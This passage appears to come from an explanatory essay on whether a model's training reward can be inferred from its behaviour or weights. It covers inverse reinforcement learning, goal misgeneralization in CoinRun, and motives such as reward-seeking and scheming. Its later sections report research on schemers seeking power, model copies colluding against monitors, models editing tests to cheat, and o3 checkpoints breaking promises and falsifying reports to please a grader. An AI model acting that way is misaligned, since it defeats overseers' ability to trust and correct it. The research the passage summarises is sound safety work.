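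R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, the additions to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The return of every run that starts in s₀ changes by this same amount, whatever the agent does, so the best policy under R₁ is also the best under R₂.

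Suppose an agent starts in state A. It can stop at once or go on to state B and finish from there. The discount rate is 0.9, and the potential is 20 at B and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A → B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| B → end | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| A → end | 5 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |

Under R₁, the route through B has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under R₂, it has a return of 18 + 0.9 × (−10), which is also 9. Stopping has a return of 5 in both cases, so the agent should go through B under either reward. But R₁ rewards finishing by the longer route, whereas R₂ rewards reaching B and then penalises finishing. Watching an optimal agent in this environment, at this discount rate, would never reveal which reward function it had.

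R₁ and R₂ lead to different behaviour at some other discount rates. At 0.4, the route through B is worth only 4 under R₁, so the agent should stop and take the 5. Under R₂ the route is worth 18 − 4 = 14, so the agent should still go on. An agent with R₁ goes through B only if its discount rate is above 0.5, while an agent with R₂ goes through B at any discount rate.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy are shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number. In any particular environment, many other changes also preserve it. In this environment, the reward for stopping could be 8 and the agent should still go through B.

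### How much each kind of evidence fixes

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for different kinds of evidence. They take something that can be computed from a reward function, such as an optimal policy, and group together the rewards that yield the same result. They call this division an *invariance partition*. With unlimited data, an observer can find out which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

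The *Q-function* is the most informative of the objects discussed here. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy afterwards. In the example, the optimal Q-values at A are 9 for going on and 5 for stopping under both rewards, but the Q-value of finishing from B is 10 under R₁ and −10 under R₂. An observer who knows these values can calculate the reward for any step by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the step's Q-value. For the step from A to B, this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 under R₁ and 9 − 0.9 × (−10) = 18 under R₂.

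The Q-function still does not determine how an action's reward depends on the state it leads to. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 20 and 0 give the same Q-function as rewards of 10 and 10, because their averages are equal. Rewards for impossible steps can take any value without changing the Q-function. Skalse and colleagues call such changes *S′-redistribution*.

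A policy is less informative, but how much less depends on how the agent makes mistakes. IRL researchers often assume that an agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that it tries every action sometimes but favours the better ones:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With β = 1, an agent at A would stop 1.8 per cent of the time under R₁, because stopping is worth 4 less than going on. If stopping gave a reward of 8, the difference would be 1, and the agent would stop 27 per cent of the time. The frequency of its mistakes therefore shows how much worse one option is than another, but it cannot separate R₁ from R₂, since the difference is 4 under both. A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β fixes the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

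An optimal agent never makes these informative mistakes. Even an observer who knows every optimal action in every state could assign almost any values to the states and build a reward to match, as long as the optimal actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions achieve less, by any amount. In the example, the reward for stopping could be 8.99 or −1,000.

| What the observer knows | What stays open | In the example |
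| --- | --- | --- |
| The optimal Q-function | S′-redistribution | R₁ and R₂ are distinguishable |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy, with β | S′-redistribution and shaping | R₁ and R₂ both fit, but a reward of 8 for stopping does not |
| All optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | R₁, R₂ and a reward of 8 for stopping all fit |

Under the Boltzmann assumption, a zero reward also no longer explains every behaviour. An agent with zero reward would choose evenly between its options, so an agent that goes through B 98 per cent of the time must have some other reward. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that earlier papers often used a constant reward to show that IRL is ill-posed, which they think wrongly suggests that rewards are never identifiable.

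Some recent work responds to the ambiguity by estimating the whole *feasible set* of rewards that fit the behaviour and leaving the choice among them for later, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli explain in *Offline Inverse RL*. Ramachandran and Amir had earlier combined the observed actions with prior knowledge to give every reward a probability. But R₁ and R₂ make the observed behaviour equally likely, so by Bayes' rule, watching the agent does not change the odds between them. If an observer ends up favouring R₁, perhaps because it is simpler or because engineers seldom penalise finishing, the preference comes entirely from the observer's prior beliefs.

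Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward, although it may never recover that reward. An auditor could likewise use either R₁ or R₂ to predict a model's behaviour in familiar conditions, but not to identify the training objective.

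Predicting behaviour in new conditions is also risky. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small change in the environment can expose large differences between rewards that used to be equivalent. Suppose that going on from A has always led to B, but in a new environment it leads straight to the end one time in a hundred. The old behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for going from A straight to the end. The feasible set contains rewards that assign this transition plus a million and others that assign it minus a million, and these make opposite actions optimal. The result holds only if the reward can depend on where the agent lands, not just on the state and the action.

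The table's three rows are in this order because the Boltzmann-rational policy can be computed from the optimal Q-function, and the optimal actions can be computed from either. Skalse and colleagues prove that if one object can be computed from another, it inherits all of the other's ambiguity (*Proposition 2.3*). If two rewards yield the same Q-function, for example, anything computed from the Q-function alone must also be the same for both.

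This principle applies to trained networks. With the data, random seed and optimizer held fixed, the training objective determines the weights, and the weights determine the behaviour. If two objectives produce the same weights, no probe, ablation, circuit diagram or future interpretability tool can distinguish them, because all of these methods work from the weights. But the principle also implies that weights are never more ambiguous about the objective than behaviour is, and they may be less so.

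Reading a learner's internals can sometimes reveal a difference in training reward that its behaviour does not. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares two learners that store their Q-values in a table. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ. The other does not, but each of its Q-values starts out higher by Φ(s), the potential of the state. Wiewiora proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad range of ways of choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. Because the updates are identical, the tables still differ by Φ(s) at the end. Someone who could read the tables, and knew that learning had finished, could therefore work out which learner had received the shaping rewards. If learning had stopped halfway, the reader could not tell whether a high value came from the rewards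 or from the starting point.

### A second discount rate or environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for the IRL equivalent of learning the difference between two numbers as well as their sum. They studied an agent that receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight λ. Like a Boltzmann-rational agent, it takes every action sometimes. They proved that the rewards compatible with its policy are exactly those of the form

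f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and *v* assigns any number one likes to each state. A simple count shows why. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward consists of *nk* numbers. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state. They correspond to the agent's expected future success from that state. Behaviour reflects the immediate reward and this future value together, and an observer of a single policy cannot separate them.

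A second agent with the same reward and a different discount rate can make the separation possible, because it weighs the future differently. In the example, let *x* be the reward for going on minus the reward for stopping, and let *y* be the reward for finishing from B. With λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds that the agent goes on is *x* + γ*y*. Suppose that an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 goes on 98.2 per cent of the time, and one with a discount rate of 0.4 does so 26.9 per cent of the time. The observer then has two equations:

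x + 0.9y = 4

x + 0.4y = −1

Subtracting one from the other gives *y* = 10, and then *x* = −5. This matches R₁ and rules out R₂, under which the agent with the lower discount rate would have gone on more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Something remains open even so. If going on and stopping both paid 3 more, neither agent would behave differently, because both leave A immediately and never return. Cao and colleagues state a condition that excludes such leftovers. They call two decision problems, with discount rates γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities τ and τ̃, *value-distinguishing* if the equation

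w(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ τ̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions *w* and *w̃* is constant. In other words, no real change in the values of the states could go unnoticed in both problems at once. If two agents share a reward and their problems meet this condition, their policies fix the reward up to adding a constant. The problems can differ in discount rate, in how the environment responds to actions, or in both. The condition usually requires that the actions have sufficiently varied effects, and the example with A and B has too few choices to meet it.

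A single agent can sometimes provide enough evidence if it faces a deadline. Its policy changes as time runs out, which has a similar effect to changing the discount rate. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed this case for environments without randomness, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random ones. The observer must know the reward for the final state, and the reward for each step must stay the same over time.

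These results are encouraging but may be hard to use in practice. When the two problems are too similar, small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimated reward. With discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89 in the example, an error of 0.1 in one log-odds value would shift the estimate of *y* by 10, which is as large as the true value. The theorem also assumes that both agents have the same reward and that each has fully adapted to its own circumstances. An auditor usually has only one finished network. The auditor can easily place it in a new environment, but the network may have learned to go to B as a fixed habit and may continue to do so when the reward no longer favours it. The equations would then yield a reward that explains the habit, or no consistent reward.

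### Wrong assumptions about the agent

Every inference so far relied on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent's reward leads to its behaviour. People are neither optimal nor exactly Boltzmann-rational, and there is little reason to expect a trained network to be either. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

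The assumption of optimality tolerates no error, except in trivial cases. The Boltzmann assumption is more robust. Using the wrong β gives the inferred reward the wrong scale, but it still ranks all policies correctly. If the observer only needs to know which policies are optimal, the Boltzmann assumption works as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

Mistakes about the discount rate are much more dangerous. Suppose the agent in the example has a discount rate of 0.89, but the observer believes it is 0.9. One of the rewards that look equivalent to R₁ at 0.9 has a potential of −1,000 at B. It gives −900 for going on and 1,010 for finishing, so the route through B is worth −900 + 909 = 9, as before. At 0.89 the same route is worth −900 + 898.9 = −1.1, and the agent should stop instead. With larger potentials, even smaller errors would change the best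 choice. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. The same is true of errors about how the environment responds to actions.

This result describes the worst case. An IRL method biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to choose −900 and 1,010 when 0 and 10 fit equally well, but that choice would come from the bias rather than the behaviour. The problem is also realistic for trained networks, since developers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and, as Skalse and Abate note, it can be hard to find out afterwards which one they used.

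Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a tiny reward for going left behaves almost exactly like one with a tiny reward for going right, since both choose nearly at random. A slight error in the measured policy could therefore reverse the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that this problem affects every behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, although they expect rewards so close to zero to be unusual.

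Some agents do not discount the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. The person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better than a constant rate. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer who assumed a constant discount rate might conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents of this kind, IRL generally cannot recover enough about the reward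 to identify even the correct optimal policy.

### Inferring the planner as well as the reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that inferring the behavioural model from the data too, instead of assuming one, makes the problem far worse. The paper describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the *planner* p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

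Any reward whatsoever can be part of such a pair, because one can always choose a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. This remains true for an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly. Several pairs are especially simple. For the agent that goes from A to B and then finishes, they would be:

- an *indifferent* planner, which always follows this route, together with a reward of zero;
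- a *greedy* planner, which considers only the next reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else;
- an *anti-greedy* planner, which picks the lowest immediate reward, together with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.

Every pair also has a negated counterpart (−p, −R), in which the planner reverses the sign of the reward before using it. An agent that wants the 10 and plans perfectly behaves the same as one that hates the 10 and plans as badly as possible.

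Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out these contrived-looking explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, a program can apply the planner to the reward to obtain the policy, and then needs only a few more lines to construct any of the three pairs above from that policy. So none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The negated twin needs only two changes of sign, so we cannot use simplicity even to determine whether an agent likes or dislikes something.

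A reasonable account of a human being is probably much more complex, because it would have to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment the paper discusses, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This half of the argument is a conjecture with qualitative support, not a proof. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. The argument requires only a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

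Observing the agent in more environments would not solve the problem either. Cao and colleagues could resolve their ambiguity this way because they assumed a known planner, but an unknown planner could behave in any way in each new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these cannot come from observation alone. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share such assumptions.

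### What white-box access adds

The planner is hidden from someone who only observes behaviour, but it may be visible inside a network. Four networks could all go from A to B and then finish, but choose their actions differently. One stores the route as a fixed response to each state. Another scores each immediate action and picks the highest, and a third scores them but picks the lowest. The fourth predicts where each action leads, scores the outcomes and chooses the action with the best result. An auditor who understood the computation could distinguish them, and interventions would also help. If the auditor set the internal score for finishing from B very low, the fourth network should stop at A, while the one with the fixed route would carry on as before.

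Some ambiguity about sign remains. When a network computes a score for each option and picks the highest, one could still call the score a penalty and say that the network seeks the largest penalty. The definition of a pursued goal settles the sign by stipulation, because it counts only outcomes that the model chooses actions to bring about. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is fairly harmless for an auditor who wants to know what a network is steering towards, but it would be less so if applied to a person, since people sometimes bring about things they don't want.

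The network may also not represent the reward at all. To act well at A, it only has to compute that going on is better than stopping. It doesn't need the 10 or the 5, and training may leave no trace of them in its computation. Some reinforcement learning methods train a separate network to estimate future reward, and if developers release only the policy, the released weights lack the most useful evidence. An auditor who does find accurate Q-values, and knows the discount rate, can calculate the reward up to S′-redistribution.

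Even an auditor lucky enough to find a clear goal in the network may not learn which reward selected it. Suppose the network represents B, predicts which actions lead there and chooses them, and intervening on its representation of B changes its choice as expected. Its goal is then to reach B. But training with either R₁ or R₂ could have produced this network, because reaching B leads to a reward of 10 under R₁, and R₂ gives 18 for reaching B. This is true even though finishing from B is good under one reward and bad under the other.

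To infer the training objective from the goal the network pursues, the auditor would have to know how training turned the objective into a network. The training process acts as a second planner, outside the network, that takes a reward, data and starting weights and produces a policy. Reading the mechanism may reveal how the network turns its goal into actions without revealing how this outer planner worked. Armstrong and Mindermann's odd pairs have counterparts here. An engineer who maximises R and one who minimises −R carry out exactly the same updates, which is a harmless version of the negated pair. A compiler such as Tracr resembles the indifferent planner, since it writes the same weights whatever reward anyone has in mind.

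Even so, an auditor of networks is in a better position than someone trying to infer what a person wants. Developers use a fairly small number of training methods, most of them well documented, and do not deliberately choose optimizers that minimize reward. An auditor can therefore check assumptions about the outer planner by asking the developers or consulting their records. Knowing the training method makes most of the contrived pairs implausible. Choosing between R₁ and R₂ is harder, because both are plausible rewards for the same method. If training on either one produces the same policy, an auditor can tell which was used only if the two training runs leave different traces in the weights.

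## One selection criterion, several possible goals

A network that pursues B could have come from training on either R₁ or R₂, so an auditor cannot infer the reward from the goal. The auditor also cannot infer the goal from the reward, because training on a single reward can produce networks with different goals, or with none. These networks may behave alike until they encounter a situation that training did not include.

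### What a system is optimized for and what it optimizes

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between an optimized object and an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for an object that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches through options, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent meets this definition. A network it produces may also meet it, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its behaviour.

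Their "base objective" is roughly the training objective, and their "behavioral objective" is the revealed objective. The "mesa-objective" is a pursued goal that the network serves by searching. To show how it can differ from the base objective, they imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things would give the same scores there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the trained agent might go for either. Its choice depends on the objective it acquired, since the reward plays no part once training is over. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making them care about doing so. (They add that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny.)

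In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a capable agent will not necessarily come to pursue reward itself, although many researchers expected it to. The argument applies at least to methods that directly make well-rewarded actions more probable. Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising the rubbish and moving the arm. If no thought about reward contributed to the action, the update has no such thought to strengthen. Turner accepts that training selects agents that get high reward, but adds that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward, such as reaching the only red object. The argument is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges that pretraining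 changes the starting point, but does not analyse that case.

### The agent that learned to go right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game called CoinRun to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

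An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the difference could easily come from the agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Their paper promotes a company's own algorithm, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a slight effect.

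The same reward for touching the coin produced some agents that sought the coin and others that ran past it, depending on where the coin appeared in the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in 2 per cent of those levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

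The original experiment is also a better example for premise 3 than L and 2L. Suppose a second team had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end instead of touching the coin. As Armstrong and colleagues note, the two rewards are equal on all the training levels. With the same seed, the optimizer would therefore make the same updates and produce identical weights. The objectives differ in substance, because they reward different behavior on any level with a coin in the middle, but no one could tell from the weights which one the engineers had written.

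One team's program checks for contact with the coin, and the other's checks the agent's position. This difference never affected an update, so one could reasonably call them the same criterion if "criterion" means only the rewards that the agent actually received. But as with the marbles and the filter, an auditor would have to look at the program to learn which check the team used.

There was selection for going right because it led to the reward, as there was for long sessions in the invented video service. It is less clear that the agent had a goal. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that is easier to predict by assuming that the agent pursues some reward than by assuming that it has a fixed response to each observation. In a small grid world, their test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position,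 and 0.07 to one that wandered at random away from its familiar path. The test assesses behaviour, and they say explicitly that they did not show their agents to be mesa-optimizers. The CoinRun agent might represent the end of the level and plan a way there, or it might have a strong habit of moving right.

### Three motives with the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a general method for working out which motives a training process favours. They start from *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. The robot's routine for grabbing rubbish is one. A pattern's *influence* is the extent to which the model's actions depend on it. They suggest, as an illustration, removing the pattern and measuring how far the probabilities of the model's actions move:

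influence = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ action probabilities with it)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they are identical. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. The model's central claim is that we should expect patterns whose behaviour causes them to be selected.

For a coding agent, Mallen and Shlegeris draw the causes and effects of selection as a graph. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

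1. The agent writes some code.
2. The code passes a number of tests, and a *reward model*, a separate network that judges quality, gives it a score.
3. The reward is the sum of the two.
4. The optimizer strengthens the patterns responsible for a high reward, so they have influence in the deployed model.
5. That influence has further effects in the world, such as long-term power for the AI.

A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. To see how strongly training favours a motivation, one finds its outcome on the graph and checks whether pursuing that outcome would also lead to selection. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty and expects a wrong answer. An agent that wants only to write correct code passes nine, while one that adds a special case for the faulty test passes all ten. Any of three kinds of motivation could lead an agent to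 add the special case.

| Kind of motive | What the agent seeks | Why it passes the faulty test | What it might do elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence for its own sake | Passing raises the reward | Keep doing whatever would be reinforced |
| Schemer | A later effect of deployment, such as long-term power | A high reward helps it to be deployed | Try to gain power when it has a good opportunity |
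| Kludge | A mixture of nearer things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Passing tests is one of those things | Anything from its usual behaviour to seeking power, depending on the mixture |

All three agents can earn the maximum reward if they are competent. The honest programmer falls short because the reward is flawed, so training works against the motive the developers intended.

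The same ambiguity appears within a single row of the table. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 follow-up by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one agent that wants a high reward for the whole task and another that cares only about the reward still to come after its current action. When developers give a single reward at the end and don't discount it, the two quantities are equal at every step, so the agents behave identically. The agents can behave differently when rewards arrive at several points. In theory, the second agent would be less dangerous, since it is very hard to seize power with one action.

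### What decides between them

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayes' rule. How well a motive's behaviour scores in training acts like the evidence, and everything else that makes the motive more or less likely is an "implicit prior". If three motives earn the same reward, only their priors make one more likely than another.

These priors favour different motives. A single goal that applies everywhere may take up less of the network than a long list of habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Very many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which also favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why reward serves its goal, and a habit skips that reasoning. If training never gives the schemer a reason to do anything except seek reward, the rest of its reasoning may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Pretraining also matters because it affects which ways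 of cheating a model tries, and training can reward only those. Mallen and Shlegeris do not quantify these effects. They expect real models to fall short of the maximum reward, which leaves some room for the intended motives.

Researchers have modelled part of the question as a race between reasoning about reward and learning each task's own tricks. Let *p* be the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt. Let *r* be its average reward when it does, and *l* its average reward when it relies on tricks. Its expected reward is then

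E = p·r + (1 − p)·l

If training adjusts *p* through its log-odds *x*, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the gradient is

∂E/∂x = p(1 − p)(r − l)

With *p* = 0.001, *r* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.3, this is only about 0.0005, so a rare way of thinking grows slowly even when it works much better. Meanwhile the model gets better at the tricks, so *l* rises. Once *l* reaches *r*, the pressure towards reasoning about reward disappears.

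Suppose the model trains on *n* different tasks, and that reasoning about reward carries over fully from one to another while tricks don't carry over at all. Every task then reinforces the value of *x*, but only one task reinforces each trick. With enough tasks, reasoning about reward overtakes the tricks. If it starts out ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many tasks to do so. This simplified picture sorts all thinking into two kinds and leaves out any help that one gives the other, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to a real training run without experiments. But it shows how two developers could use the same rewards for the same kinds of task and get models with different motives, because one had a more varied set of tasks or a different pretrained model.

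Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph leaves out much. Motives may depend on the order of events. For example, a model caught cheating early in training might never try a subtler cheat that would have received more reward. Developers also test models before release, which adds another stage of selection. After release, copies of a model that share a memory could pass ideas to one another, and the ideas that spread need not be those that training favoured. Long reflection could also lead a model to aims very different from any that were selected. This may be the most serious omission, since reflection might be the main source of very capable systems' motives.

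### Looking for a goal inside the network

Someone who could follow the whole computation should be able to distinguish the three kinds of motive. A schemer would need to represent some distant outcome, connect it to deployment and connect deployment to reward. A reward-seeker would not need to represent that outcome. A kludge of simple habits might contain separate responses to test files and to features the reward model scores highly, without representing a grader. Researchers could test these descriptions by intervening on the network. Removing the representation of the distant outcome should change a schemer's behaviour but not a reward-seeker's.

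This distinction matters when developers use one copy of a model to watch another for misconduct. Redwood Research expects a model that cares only about reward for its current task to report the other copy, as long as reporting is rewarded, whereas two schemers with the same long-term goal would have a reason to collude.

An auditor who knew the motive would learn much less about the criterion. A competent schemer that wants long-term power would try to score well whether the developers rewarded passing tests, polite answers or short programs, so its goal is compatible with almost any criterion. A reward-seeker would adapt in the same way, although its beliefs about graders might include an accurate description of the one that scored it. A kludge is probably the most informative, because its parts developed around particular things that brought reward. Even then, if the reward came from reaching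 a coin on the right-hand side of the screen, the auditor might find a preference for that side and never think of the coin.

The first difficulty in practice is that the network may have no part that corresponds to a motive. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to describe and predict behaviour, without claiming that such a part exists.

In CoinRun, two components of the same agent learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes the agent's goal harder to identify. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent by an *actor-critic* method, in which an actor chooses the moves and a critic estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The two components learned from the same rewards and shared much of their network. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the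 end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An auditor who took the critic's values for the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop.

Another idea is to train a network on one reward, continue training it on a second, and treat the change in the weights as a representation of the new goal. This would work only if the network stored its goal separately and used that goal to work out its actions each time. If the network consists of habits, the second round of training changes those habits directly, and may also change how the network represents its surroundings. Reversing the change in the weights does not necessarily reverse the goal, and in one informal attempt it did not.

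Researchers have had more success detecting whether a model represents its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two results from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from the representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting its actions. But most of the changes were in style and presentation, and the intervention could not show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake. Anthropic also needed the reward function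 to measure the fall in reward, and that function is what an outside auditor would be trying to discover.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also test for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs. If a model does what it thinks the grader rewards, its behaviour should change once it believes the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. They chose this over stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and respond to that instead.

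Their early experiments had a flaw. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumed that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader an opponent. One copy of the model read that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and another copy read the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

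Δ = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double)

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit scale lets the researchers compare habits that start out rare with habits that start out common.

They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

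They then applied it to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of rival authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the pull towards the grader grew during reinforcement learning. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

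Another experiment tested the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
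| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more strongly reward-seeking of the two.

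The o3 results come from a single training run, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. The test also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval in order to reach deployment, since both follow the grader. It also does not identify what the grader in the model's original training rewarded. The late o3 checkpoint chose quotation marks to match preferences that the researchers had made up, which shows only that it was tracking a grader.

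## Choices among finished models leave no mark in the weights

When one reward can produce models with different goals, developers also have to choose which model to keep. They often choose after training ends, so their reasons for keeping a model don't affect its weights. Two firms with the same training objective could therefore release identical networks that they chose for different reasons. This is the easiest way to satisfy premise 3, that different criteria can yield the same mechanism.

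### What developers choose between

Developers can repeat a training run with several random seeds. They can also run a *sweep*, in which they train one model for each combination of settings such as step size and weight decay. Every run produces a series of checkpoints, any of which developers could release.

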